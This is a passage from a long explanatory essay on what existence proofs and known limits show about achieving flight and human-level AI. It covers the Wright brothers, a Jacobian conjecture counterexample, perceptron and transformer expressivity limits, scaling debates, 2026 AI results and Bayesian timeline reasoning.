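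Newcomb wrote that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly." A bird has its own brain and muscles, while a flying machine has to carry a pilot, who weighs more than any flying bird, and an engine much clumsier than muscle. He also argued that larger machines would be harder to fly, because doubling every dimension multiplies the weight by eight but the wing area by only four, so each part of the wing has to hold up twice as much. He therefore expected the first successful machine to be the smallest, built by a watchmaker and able to carry nothing heavier than an insect. Carrying a man would require "some new metal or some new force". By 1903 he thought it had been demonstrated, as well as any physical fact could be, that no combination of known materials, machines and forces would let people fly long distances.

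Wilbur and Orville Wright flew that December, in a machine made of wood, cloth and wire with a petrol engine.

Newcomb was right that birds do not prove people can fly, and his law of scale is correct. But lift increases with the square of speed, so a machine with twice the dimensions can stay up by flying about 1.4 (√2) times as fast. It then needs about 11 (8 × 1.4) times the power from an engine that weighs only eight times as much. That makes large machines harder to build, but Newcomb didn't work out the actual weights and engine powers needed to tell whether one could carry a person.

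Newcomb's other mistake was to expect strength to come from the material. He wanted a sheet of metal 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. In 1869, Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* had likewise called flight "theoretically practicable, but practically impracticable" until someone discovered a better material. The Wrights instead got their stiffness from the arrangement of the parts, with one wing above the other and struts and wires between them. Newcomb had shown that some designs would fail and concluded that all of them would, even though he had conceded, in answer to Alexander Graham Bell, that his law applied only to machines of the same design.

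A working model did not guarantee a working full-sized aircraft either. The astronomer Samuel Langley flew steam-driven models in 1896 and announced, in an article reprinted in Library of America (2013), that he had demonstrated "the practicability of mechanical flight". In 1903 he twice tried to launch a full-sized version, and its wings collapsed both times.

A bird's wings both hold it up and push it forward, but the Wrights used wings for lift and propellers for thrust. They may have taken a method of control from birds. Control was the problem they considered hardest, according to NASA's *Unpowered Aircraft (1900 -1902)*. *The Critical Twist* (Callander, 1989) quotes a letter from 1900 in which Wilbur explains that buzzards regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. He found a way to do the same while idly twisting a cardboard bicycle inner-tube box. When their gliders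 slipped sideways, the brothers added a fixed tail fin and then turned it into a movable rudder.

The Wright brothers also had to learn a great deal that they could not learn by watching birds. In 1901 they tested 38 model wings in a wind tunnel, each at 45 different angles, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. They made over 1,000 piloted glides. Even after the first powered flights, they had trouble with the controls until 1905. Orville later doubted that they had learned anything original from birds. He compared learning from birds to learning magic from a magician, because people notice how a trick works only once they know what to look for.

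### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps made of polynomials, which send a point such as (x, y, z) to another point. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much a map stretches or squeezes the space around each point. If it is never zero, two points that are close enough together never land in the same place. The conjecture is that, in this case, no two points anywhere land in the same place, and another polynomial map undoes the first.

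On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample that he had found with Fable:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The Jacobian determinant of F is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture implies that F never sends two different points to the same point. But F sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For the second point, xy is −3/2, so the first part of F is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Working out the determinant takes longer but needs only ordinary calculus. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and other computer checks appeared on the day of the announcement.

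Finding the map was far harder. Terence Tao explains why in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have had terms up to degree 18. For it to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients must all be zero, but the three polynomials have only 120 adjustable coefficients each. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find a solution. Even with only whole-number coefficients between −12 and 12, there would be about 10⁵⁰⁰ maps to test.

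Mathematicians soon worked out where such a map could come from. In Tao's version, we multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the linear polynomial we started with, so three different starting pairs give the same cubic. But as long as the linear polynomial and the quadratic share no root, a small change to the pair always changes the cubic. The conjecture rules out this combination, and the remaining work is to reduce the example to three dimensions. One step still seems miraculous to Tao, who has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

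Unlike Shannon, who proved that good codes exist without producing a usable one, Alpöge and Fable produced an actual counterexample, which can be checked with a short calculation. Their counterexample is in three dimensions and does not settle the conjecture in two, where it is still open.

### What an existence proof gives a builder

The most basic benefit of knowing that something can be done is a reason to keep looking for a way to do it. Mathematicians spent decades trying to prove the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, with no way of knowing that no proof existed. Coding engineers after 1948 knew that better codes existed and, unusually, how much better they could be. In the 1970s there were still 2.5 dB to gain, which was worth years of work to people running space probes. Once a code comes within 0.04 dB of the limit, there is little power left to save.

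An existence proof can also put an upper limit on the resources that a task requires. If an animal can do something with a certain amount of energy, no law of nature requires more. But this limit applies only to running the finished design, not to the resources needed to find it. The universal approximation theorem sets no such limit, because the number of hidden units, k, can be any size.

Some existence proofs provide a design to copy. The Jacobian map is a complete design that anyone can write down. A bird provides parts of a design for an aircraft, but it also depends on muscles and nerves that no engineer in 1903 could make.

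A rival's success is usually more informative than an example from nature, such as a bird in flight. It shows that people can do the thing with tools and knowledge available at the time, so it is evidence of feasibility as well as possibility. It is also new information, so it can give others a new reason to invest. Birds gave nobody a new reason to invest in flight in 1903, because everyone already knew about them.

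Suppose a laboratory is considering ten methods and thinks there is a 30% chance that one of them works, with no idea which. Any one method then has a 3% chance. If a rival succeeds and the laboratory is sure that the rival used one of the ten, the chance for each rises to 10%. If the rival accidentally reveals a detail that rules out all but two, the chance for each of those two rises to 50%. The laboratory has done no research of its own, but its next experiment is now about 17 times as likely to succeed.

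Something similar happened in early aviation. In April 1903 Octave Chanute, a glider enthusiast who corresponded with the Wrights, briefly described their wing-twisting to the Aero Club in France. The next year, Callander reports, Robert Esnault-Pelterie tried to copy their glider. He worried that twisting would weaken the wings, so he used small movable surfaces instead, later called ailerons. His machine didn't work well, but other builders adopted the idea. By 1908 several rivals were flying, and every successful machine had some way of moving the rear edges of its wings in opposite directions. People had long been able to watch buzzards twist their wings, but a short description of the Wrights' method spread the idea within a few years.

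Something similar has happened in AI, only faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The company reported that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think, but it kept the details secret. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and published its training method, which rewarded the model mainly for reaching correct answers. Mark Chen of OpenAI said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so it is hard to know how much DeepSeek benefited from knowing that the approach worked and how much from more direct help.

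## Limits of one method and limits of the goal

People have also made Simon Newcomb's mistake about AI, treating a limit on one method as a limit on what AI can ever do. The best-known case dates from 1969 and concerns the ancestor of today's neural networks.

### The perceptron

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the *perceptron*, which learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. The New York Times expected it to lead to a computer that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", Transformer reports.

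In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is greater than a threshold t. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT worked out what such machines can and can't compute in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). One task they studied was *parity*, which means deciding whether an odd number of inputs are on. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, there are four cases to get right:

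| x₁ | x₂ | Right answer | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

The two "yes" rows imply that w₁ + w₂ is more than 2t. The first row requires that t is not negative, so 2t is at least t, and w₁ + w₂ must be more than t. That contradicts the last row. No weights satisfy every row, so no amount of training or computing power would help.

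An extra layer removes the limit. Unit A turns on when at least one input is on (x₁ + x₂ > 0.5), and unit B turns on when both are (x₁ + x₂ > 1.5). The output unit turns on when A − B > 0.5. A − B is 1 if exactly one input is on and 0 if both or neither are. The same method works for n inputs with n extra units.

Rosenblatt's full machines also had fixed feature detectors in front of the adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can compute the parity of n inputs only if at least one detector depends on all n of them, which defeats the purpose of building an answer out of simple local features. They knew that more layers would overcome this limit, but nobody had a good way to train the extra layers. They intuitively judged that extending the machine to more layers would be "sterile", but called testing that judgment an important research problem.

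By 1971 most of the field had turned to hand-coded rules, partly because of the book. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that *backpropagation*, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, could train the extra layers. Parity was one of their test problems. Minsky and Papert's theorem still holds, but their guess about extra layers, which was the part relevant to the future of AI, was wrong.

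### What a transformer can do in one pass

Language models have a similar limit. Nearly all of them use the *transformer*, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. To produce each new *token* (a word or piece of a word), a transformer passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, it processes all the tokens at once, combining each with information from earlier ones. A longer question adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of sequential steps per new token is the same for ten words as for ten thousand.

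This matters for tasks in which each step depends on the one before. One example is finding the final order of five cups in a row after 100 instructions, each of which rearranges them in one of 60 permitted ways. A person would follow the cups move by move. A transformer that has to answer immediately can't do this, because it has only a fixed number of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that every problem a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. These problems can be solved by a circuit of fixed depth whose number of components grows only as a power of the input's length, and whose components can each take a majority vote among any number of inputs. Parity, the task that defeated the perceptron, is in TC⁰, so this limit doesn't rule it out for transformers. Theorists believe that the cup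 problem is outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved this. Unlike the Ingenia theorem, this result limits what the network can compute, so it holds however developers train the network.

But a model doesn't have to answer immediately. It can write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, and read them back. Each token it writes gives it another pass through the layers. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps for a question of length n:

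| Steps written before answering | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more. It still can't tell whether a map of one-way streets has a route between two places |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including the cups |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently |

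These limits rely on standard but unproven conjectures, and the positive results concern a slightly idealised transformer. The positive results also show that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them, which is the gap that the 100 switches illustrated earlier. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would probably take too much computation to be practical. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about chains of thought for models that do arithmetic with a limited number of digits.

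He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested the theory on problems equivalent to the cups. They trained small transformers on sequences of 8 to 128 moves. Models that learned to write down the arrangement after each move could solve sequences of every length. When the researchers erased what the models had written, accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the level of guessing. Models that wrote nothing down could solve only short sequences, and adding layers let them solve somewhat longer ones.

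He and colleagues then erased the chains of thought of larger public models on competition mathematics, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, since the models could still find the answer among them, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain.

In 2020, a transformer could not reliably follow a long series of dependent steps in one pass, and this will remain true however large transformers become. That doesn't mean language models can't follow such a series, because developers now let them write out intermediate steps over many passes.

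### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun has made the best-known argument that writing more makes things worse. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is right 90% of the time, one of 1,000 tokens 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 tries. Better training only moves the problem to longer answers, since halving the error rate doubles the length a model can manage, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out.

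The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from a mistake. LeCun's slide states the first assumption, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Miranda (2026) draws attention to the second in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. He accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems behave that way.

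The ability to recover from mistakes makes a large difference. Suppose a language model goes wrong with probability e = 0.1% at each token but, once wrong, notices and repairs the mistake with probability r = 1% at each token. In the long run it is on track r/(r + e) of the time, or about 91%, and this doesn't fall as the answer gets longer.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. If someone wrote its 17 million lines with an average of one uncorrected mistake per million lines, the formula would give the whole proof about a 1 in 24 million chance of being right. But Lean rejects a faulty step, and the writer can try again.

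LeCun's defenders reasonably answer that models may not know how to recover from a mistake. In the same commenter's example, a model analysing a chess game writes that someone has captured the queen when nobody has. Chess books don't contain such mistakes, so the model has never seen how to continue after one. It carries on as if the queen were gone, and the analysis becomes nonsense. Another comment on *Contra LeCun* replies that a model thinking out loud can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can fall as well as rise. Reinforcement training probably helps models recover, because they practise on their own attempts, including the mistaken ones.

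How often a model recovers from errors therefore has to be measured, and it should vary with the task. Recovery should be easy when a program can check each step, and hard when nothing signals that a step was wrong or when the step can't be undone. LeCun's formula may still fairly describe a long legal argument that nobody checks, or a robot carrying a tray of glasses.

### Text, sight and experience

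LeCun's other main argument is that text provides too little data. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said that all the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as a child sees in four years or as people upload to YouTube in 30 minutes. "So we cannot reach human-level intelligence by training only on text," he concluded, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

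A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has about 58 million waking seconds in four years, so LeCun's figure works out to about 1.7 million bytes a second. Most of those bytes repeat what the child saw a moment earlier, whereas people wrote the text on the internet to tell each other things, so counting bytes can't show which is more useful to learn from. People born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still reach human-level intelligence. But they can touch, hear and move around, so their example doesn't refute LeCun's broader view that a mind needs experience of the physical world.

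As further evidence for that view, he notes that no robot can do what a cat can do and that no car can drive itself everywhere. He says language models have succeeded "because language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He thinks they lack a *world model*, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what an action would cause.

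LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), is also a neural network. A program that generates video has to predict every pixel, including the unpredictable movement of every leaf on a tree. JEPA compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, which omits such details. A robot using one version learned to move objects it had never seen before. LeCun calls the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026), and he left Meta to develop JEPA at a startup.

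Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, is also sceptical of scaling alone, but for different reasons. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he divided recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He meant these dates to be accurate only to within a few years (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He said it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

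One of his themes was that people generalise much better than models do. Transformer's article illustrates this with driving. Its author qualified for a driving test after 50 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 130,000 times as much practice. The comparison is a bit unfair, because a teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects move.

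Sutskever's claim differs from LeCun's, though the two are easy to confuse. LeCun thinks language models face a barrier. Sutskever was talking about what is scarce. He thinks that for five years more computing power was the surest way to improve a model, and that new ideas now are. His claim is compatible with those ideas turning out to be improvements to language models.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is somewhere between them. He said at Davos in January that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI and that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". He wants systems that learn from a few examples, keep learning after training, remember for longer, and reason and plan better.

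### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as proof that language models can't really reason. The researchers tested models that write long chains of thought on puzzles whose difficulty could be adjusted. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for 8 discs, 1,023 for 10 and 32,767 for 15.

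The models did well on small puzzles but failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less, though they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus as a co-author. He made three criticisms:

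1. Models can write only so many tokens. If each move takes about ten, 15 discs need more than 300,000, well beyond what the models could produce.
2. Some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across under the rules, and the researchers marked the models wrong for failing.
3. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, the models wrote a correct one.

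Spanish researchers later reran the experiments and reported mixed results in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When given only solvable river-crossing puzzles, models solved ones with more than 100 pairs. But they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even though the 255 moves required fit easily within the token limit.

So the limit on length doesn't explain everything, and the models of 2025 were bad at carrying out a long, exact procedure by hand. LeCun's formula fits this kind of task best, because a single slip ruins the answer. But people also make slips when they copy out a thousand moves. A person with a computer would write a program instead, and the models could do that too. The experiment tested one way of solving the puzzle, though headlines presented it as a test of whether models can reason.

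### The case that language models suffice

Sarma and colleagues call the issue of whether scaling is enough "arguably the central disagreement" in AGI forecasting. They split it into two questions: whether adding computing power and data will keep improving models at the largest sizes, and whether those improvements would ever amount to general intelligence. They disclose that language models wrote most of their first draft.

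Optimists who expect improvement to continue point to *scaling laws*, regular relationships between the resources that go into a model and the size of its prediction errors. In measurements that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, the error was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cuts the remaining error by about 11%. Similar laws have held while computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, and optimists see no reason in principle for them to fail at any particular size.

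The same formula also supports the critics' case, since every further 11% improvement takes ten times the resources. *Position* (2026), which proposes systems of cooperating agents as the route to AGI, says that scaling is effective but describes these shrinking returns as a bottleneck. Sarma and colleagues also cite an estimate that developers will use up the supply of good public text between 2026 and 2032. Optimists expect text written by models to fill the gap, but nobody knows how well it will. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), on the step from human-level to superhuman AI, suggests that the main question may be whether people can keep scaling for long enough, rather than whether scaling would work.

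Supporters of the view that the improvements amount to general intelligence note that one method has produced competence in programming, medicine, mathematics and general knowledge, which suggests to them that models learn something general. In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind compared training to evolution, in which a simple rule applied on a huge scale produced complex abilities. He pointed out that models solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data.

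Critics reply that models fail on unfamiliar problems and reason inconsistently over many steps. Some also doubt that language models could help invent their replacement, because that would take a conceptual leap the models can't make. This second doubt matters because language models that can do good AI research might lead to AGI even if no language model ever becomes AGI itself.

Evidence about sudden jumps in ability is ambiguous too. Some skills seemed to appear abruptly as models grew, which looked like a sign of deeper change. Sarma and colleagues cite research by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that attributes many of these jumps to how the tasks were scored. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and a model's accuracy on each token rises smoothly from 70% to 90% to 97%, its score on the whole task rises from 3% to 35% to 74%. The jump disappears if we score the tokens separately.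 This gives us less reason to expect sudden leaps, but it is also what steady, predictable progress would look like.

Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect scores on existing tests to keep rising, so the results to watch are those on new kinds of problems, reasoning about cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps.

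### What AI researchers think

Critics of scaling often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. Brookings reports that 76% of 475 researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general intelligence.

The 76% probably describes fewer than the 475 people who responded to the AAAI (2025) survey, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions about reasoning, and 31% answered those about robots and other embodied AI. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly at universities and only 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. People who work on alternatives to scaling may have been especially keen to answer.

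The phrase "current approaches" is also hard to interpret now. The panel worked on the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, so respondents may have disagreed about whether the phrase included them. On another question, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be *symbolic*, meaning they work by explicit logical rules.

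In a newer poll, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The poll's definition of AGI didn't mention how anyone would build it, so an expert who thinks scaling won't lead to AGI could give the same answer as one who thinks scaling is enough.

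### Results from 2026

The strongest results of the year are in mathematics. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of outside experts (Douglas, Gross and colleagues) accepted the proof in November but said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it.

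These results involve exceptionally long chains of dependent steps, as does the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But LeCun said in February that language models are strong in areas "where language supports reasoning", and he listed mathematics among them. So the proofs are strong evidence against the compounding-error argument but hardly any evidence against his argument about the physical world. Hassabis's standard also includes proposing important new conjectures, which he considers much harder than settling existing ones.

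The Remote Labor Index is a better test of whether models can act. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

LeCun had said that systems which act on their own "cannot exist without predicting consequences of actions, and LLMs cannot do this". An agent that completes two-fifths of a set of paid projects to a professional standard must be predicting some consequences. He could still say that it predicts them badly, since it fails at most of the projects, but that is a weaker claim than saying it cannot predict them at all. The completion rate also rose about 16-fold in a year.

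*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November, gives LeCun more support. Its 544 questions are easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% of them right on a single try, but only 86% on average when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already failed, so it exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. But the mistakes are mostly where LeCun would expect them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

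Overall, the evidence from 2026 fits much better with the view that the present route continues to work than with the view that it was about to stall, but it doesn't show that the route is sufficient. None of these four results involves a robot, and a system that can prove famous theorems can still misread a simple picture.

### A route that keeps its name

The dispute continues partly because the meaning of "language model" has changed since it began. In 2020 it meant a network trained only to predict text. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists two major additions since then: training on human feedback, which produced chatbots in 2022, and chains of thought in 2024. Developers have also added images, tools, and programs that let many copies of a model work together.

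Each addition lets both sides claim to have been right. When a model proves a theorem with Lean, supporters and critics agree about what happened but describe it differently. Supporters call it a language model using a tool, while critics call it a hybrid, because Lean is a symbolic system of the sort that most of the AAAI's respondents thought necessary.

The positions that Sarma and colleagues describe have the same problem. Their "scaling maximalists" think the current architecture is enough "with incremental improvements", while the more optimistic "paradigm shift advocates" think "targeted architectural innovations" are needed. If a laboratory gives a model a working long-term memory next year, people could call that either an incremental improvement or an architectural innovation.

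Astral Codex Ten suggests placing AI systems on a family tree and asking how far back AGI and today's language models would share an ancestor. For LeCun, their most recent common ancestor might be deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, which his own route also uses. For someone who thinks only memory is missing, it would be a chatbot from the past few years. This question is more informative than whether AGI needs a "new paradigm", because people who say yes to that may have very different amounts of change in mind.

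### Predictions that can fail

A useful prediction about a route has to fix what counts as the route. It could take this form:

> By [date], a system made of [parts], trained on [kinds of data and feedback], with [tools and human help] and at most [budget], will or will not reach [target and pass mark].

LeCun's view might become this prediction: "By the end of 2029, no system whose only trained part is a transformer that generates tokens one at a time will match human professionals on 95% of Remote Labor Index projects, whatever its data, tools and budget." If such a system succeeds, the prediction is wrong, even if the system used a search engine. If a system succeeds only after its developers add a separately trained world model, that success does not refute the prediction. Someone who thinks the present route suffices should be willing to bet against it.

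Small changes to the wording produce very different claims. Replacing "whatever its data" with "trained only on text" makes the prediction much safer, but it then concerns a kind of system that leading developers have stopped building. Leaving out the budget means a critic can't lose merely because someone spent more than expected, but also can't claim the route is too expensive.

The results discussed above held up well or badly depending on how clearly they defined these terms. Minsky and Papert, and later Merrill and Sabharwal, stated exactly which machine they meant, so later inventions didn't prove them wrong. LeCun's formula also defines its terms, but he applied it to systems that can correct themselves, which it doesn't cover.

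Companies often keep the design of their best models secret, so an outsider may not be able to tell whether a system contains a separate world model. Whoever makes the prediction should therefore also say who will judge it and what developers must disclose. Researchers with access to a model can remove one part at a time to see which abilities disappear, as He and colleagues did with chains of thought.

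## Why the absence of a known barrier gives no date

Nobody has found a fact that rules out human-level AI, and the claimed proofs that it is impossible have serious gaps. Concluding from this that it will arrive soon takes two inferences. The first is from "no barrier is known" to "no barrier exists", where a barrier is something that rules out human-level AI by any route. The strength of this inference depends on how hard people have looked. The second, from "no barrier exists" to "soon", needs evidence about the route, and without it almost any date is as good as another.

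### From "no barrier is known" to "no barrier exists"

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) argues that failing to find evidence of something is itself evidence that the thing doesn't exist, provided someone made a search that was more likely to turn up evidence if the thing existed than if it didn't. In such cases, the paper argues, the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong. For example, the absence of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is some evidence that no bear has visited, but it is no evidence if nobody looked, or if a friend staying in the cabin tends to cover up bear tracks.

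Stephens's argument gives the direction of the change but not its size. For that we need two numbers: b, the probability we gave to a barrier before the search, and s, the probability that the search would have found a barrier if there was one. By Bayes' rule, after a search that finds nothing,

P(barrier exists) = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)]

Take b = 30% and s = 50%. Out of 100 such cases, 30 have a barrier and the search finds 15 of them. That leaves 85 cases in which it finds nothing, and 15 of those have a barrier anyway, which is 18%. With the same b, other searches give:

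| Chance that the search would have found a barrier | Chance that one exists, after finding none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |

Astronomers face the same problem when they look for alien probes. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) starts from even odds that a region contains no probes, and calculates that the chance rises to 1/(2 − v) after a fraction v of the region has been searched and none found. Searching half the region without finding a probe raises the chance from 50% to 67%, and searching a tenth raises it to only 53%. If the pictures are too coarse to show a probe, the chance stays at 50% however many astronomers take.

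Searching again helps only if the new search could find what the old one missed. If two independent searches each had a 50% chance of finding an existing barrier, and both found nothing, the 30% would fall to 10%. If the second search only looked in the same places as the first, the figure would stay at the 18% reached after the first search.

For human-level AI, s is probably low. Few people work on impossibility proofs, and the most plausible barrier, that the job would take too much computing, is of a kind that theorists are bad at proving. They have not even proved that P ≠ NP. Such a barrier could exist without anybody having come close to finding it. Similarly, Gauss's formula undercounts the primes for some numbers, but nobody has found one because they are far too large to check.

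The brain is the better reason to doubt that there is a barrier, because it lowers b, the probability of a barrier, before any search for one starts. Someone who thinks the brain brings b down to 5% can be 95% confident that the target is achievable, even if every search so far provided no evidence.

### From "no barrier exists" to "soon"

Let p be the probability that people can ever reach the target. Let G(t) be the probability that they reach it within t years, assuming that they can reach it at all. Then

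P(arrival within t years) = p × G(t)

Arguments about barriers are arguments about p. The date is in G. The simplest version of G has a constant hazard rate h, the chance of arrival in the next year given that the capability has not arrived yet. The chance of getting through t years without it is (1 − h)ᵗ, so G(t) = 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ. Over ten years this gives:

| Yearly hazard | p = 0.70 | p = 0.95 | p = 1 |
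|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 46% | 62% | 65% |

Suppose someone proved that nothing stands in the way of human-level AI. A person who had put p, the probability that it can be reached, at 0.95 would raise it to 1. Their forecast that it arrives within ten years would rise from 62% to 65% if they assumed a hazard (the yearly chance of arrival, given that it can be reached) of 10%, or from 9.1% to 9.6% if they assumed 1%. Two people who agree about p but disagree in this way about the hazard would have forecasts that differ by a factor of about seven.

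Over long periods p matters more. With a 1% annual hazard, G reaches 99% after 500 years, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the target is achievable at all. A low p also matters over any period. If Landgrebe and Smith were right, p would be zero and G would make no difference.

### Telling "never" from "late"

Medical statisticians use the same formula. After treatment for cancer, some patients are cured and will never relapse, while the others will relapse sooner or later. In 1949 Boag proposed a way to model such a mixed group, and Berkson and Gage developed it in 1952, according to *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026). Statisticians call it the *mixture cure model*. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write the share of patients who have not relapsed by time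 t as

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × Sᵤ(t)

Here 1 − p is the share of patients who are cured, and Sᵤ(t) is the share of uncured patients who are still well at time t. If we replace relapse with the arrival of a capability, a cured patient corresponds to a capability that never arrives, and the chance that the capability has arrived by time t is 1 − S(t) = p × G(t).

No test can identify the cured patients, so statisticians have to estimate p from the level at which the curve flattens, which takes a long record. Imagine two groups of 100 patients. In the first, half are cured and each of the rest has a 4% chance of relapse every month. In the second, nobody is cured and everyone has a 2% chance every month. After ten months, we would expect 83 patients to be well in the first group and 82 in the second, so a doctor could not yet tell which group was which. After 100 months, we would expect 51 and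 13.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues show the same thing with a leukaemia trial that followed patients for about seven years. The full curve is flat for more than a year at the end, which suggests that most patients who were going to relapse had done so. When they cut the data off after one year, the curve is still falling and has no flat part to measure. They also cite a comparison of six cancer trials, each analysed at an early and a later date. The early estimates of average survival were sometimes far off, and nobody could have predicted the direction of the error.

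AI research is a harder case because there is only one history to observe. The entire record on human-level AI is a series of years, starting in 1956, in which it had not arrived.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, calculates how little we can infer from such a record. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more money, and counted years of trying from 1956. In his model, the chance of success each year starts at 1 in X and falls to 1 in (X + n) after n failed years. He gave a 20% probability to AGI being impossible and asked what that probability should have become after 64 years without AGI.

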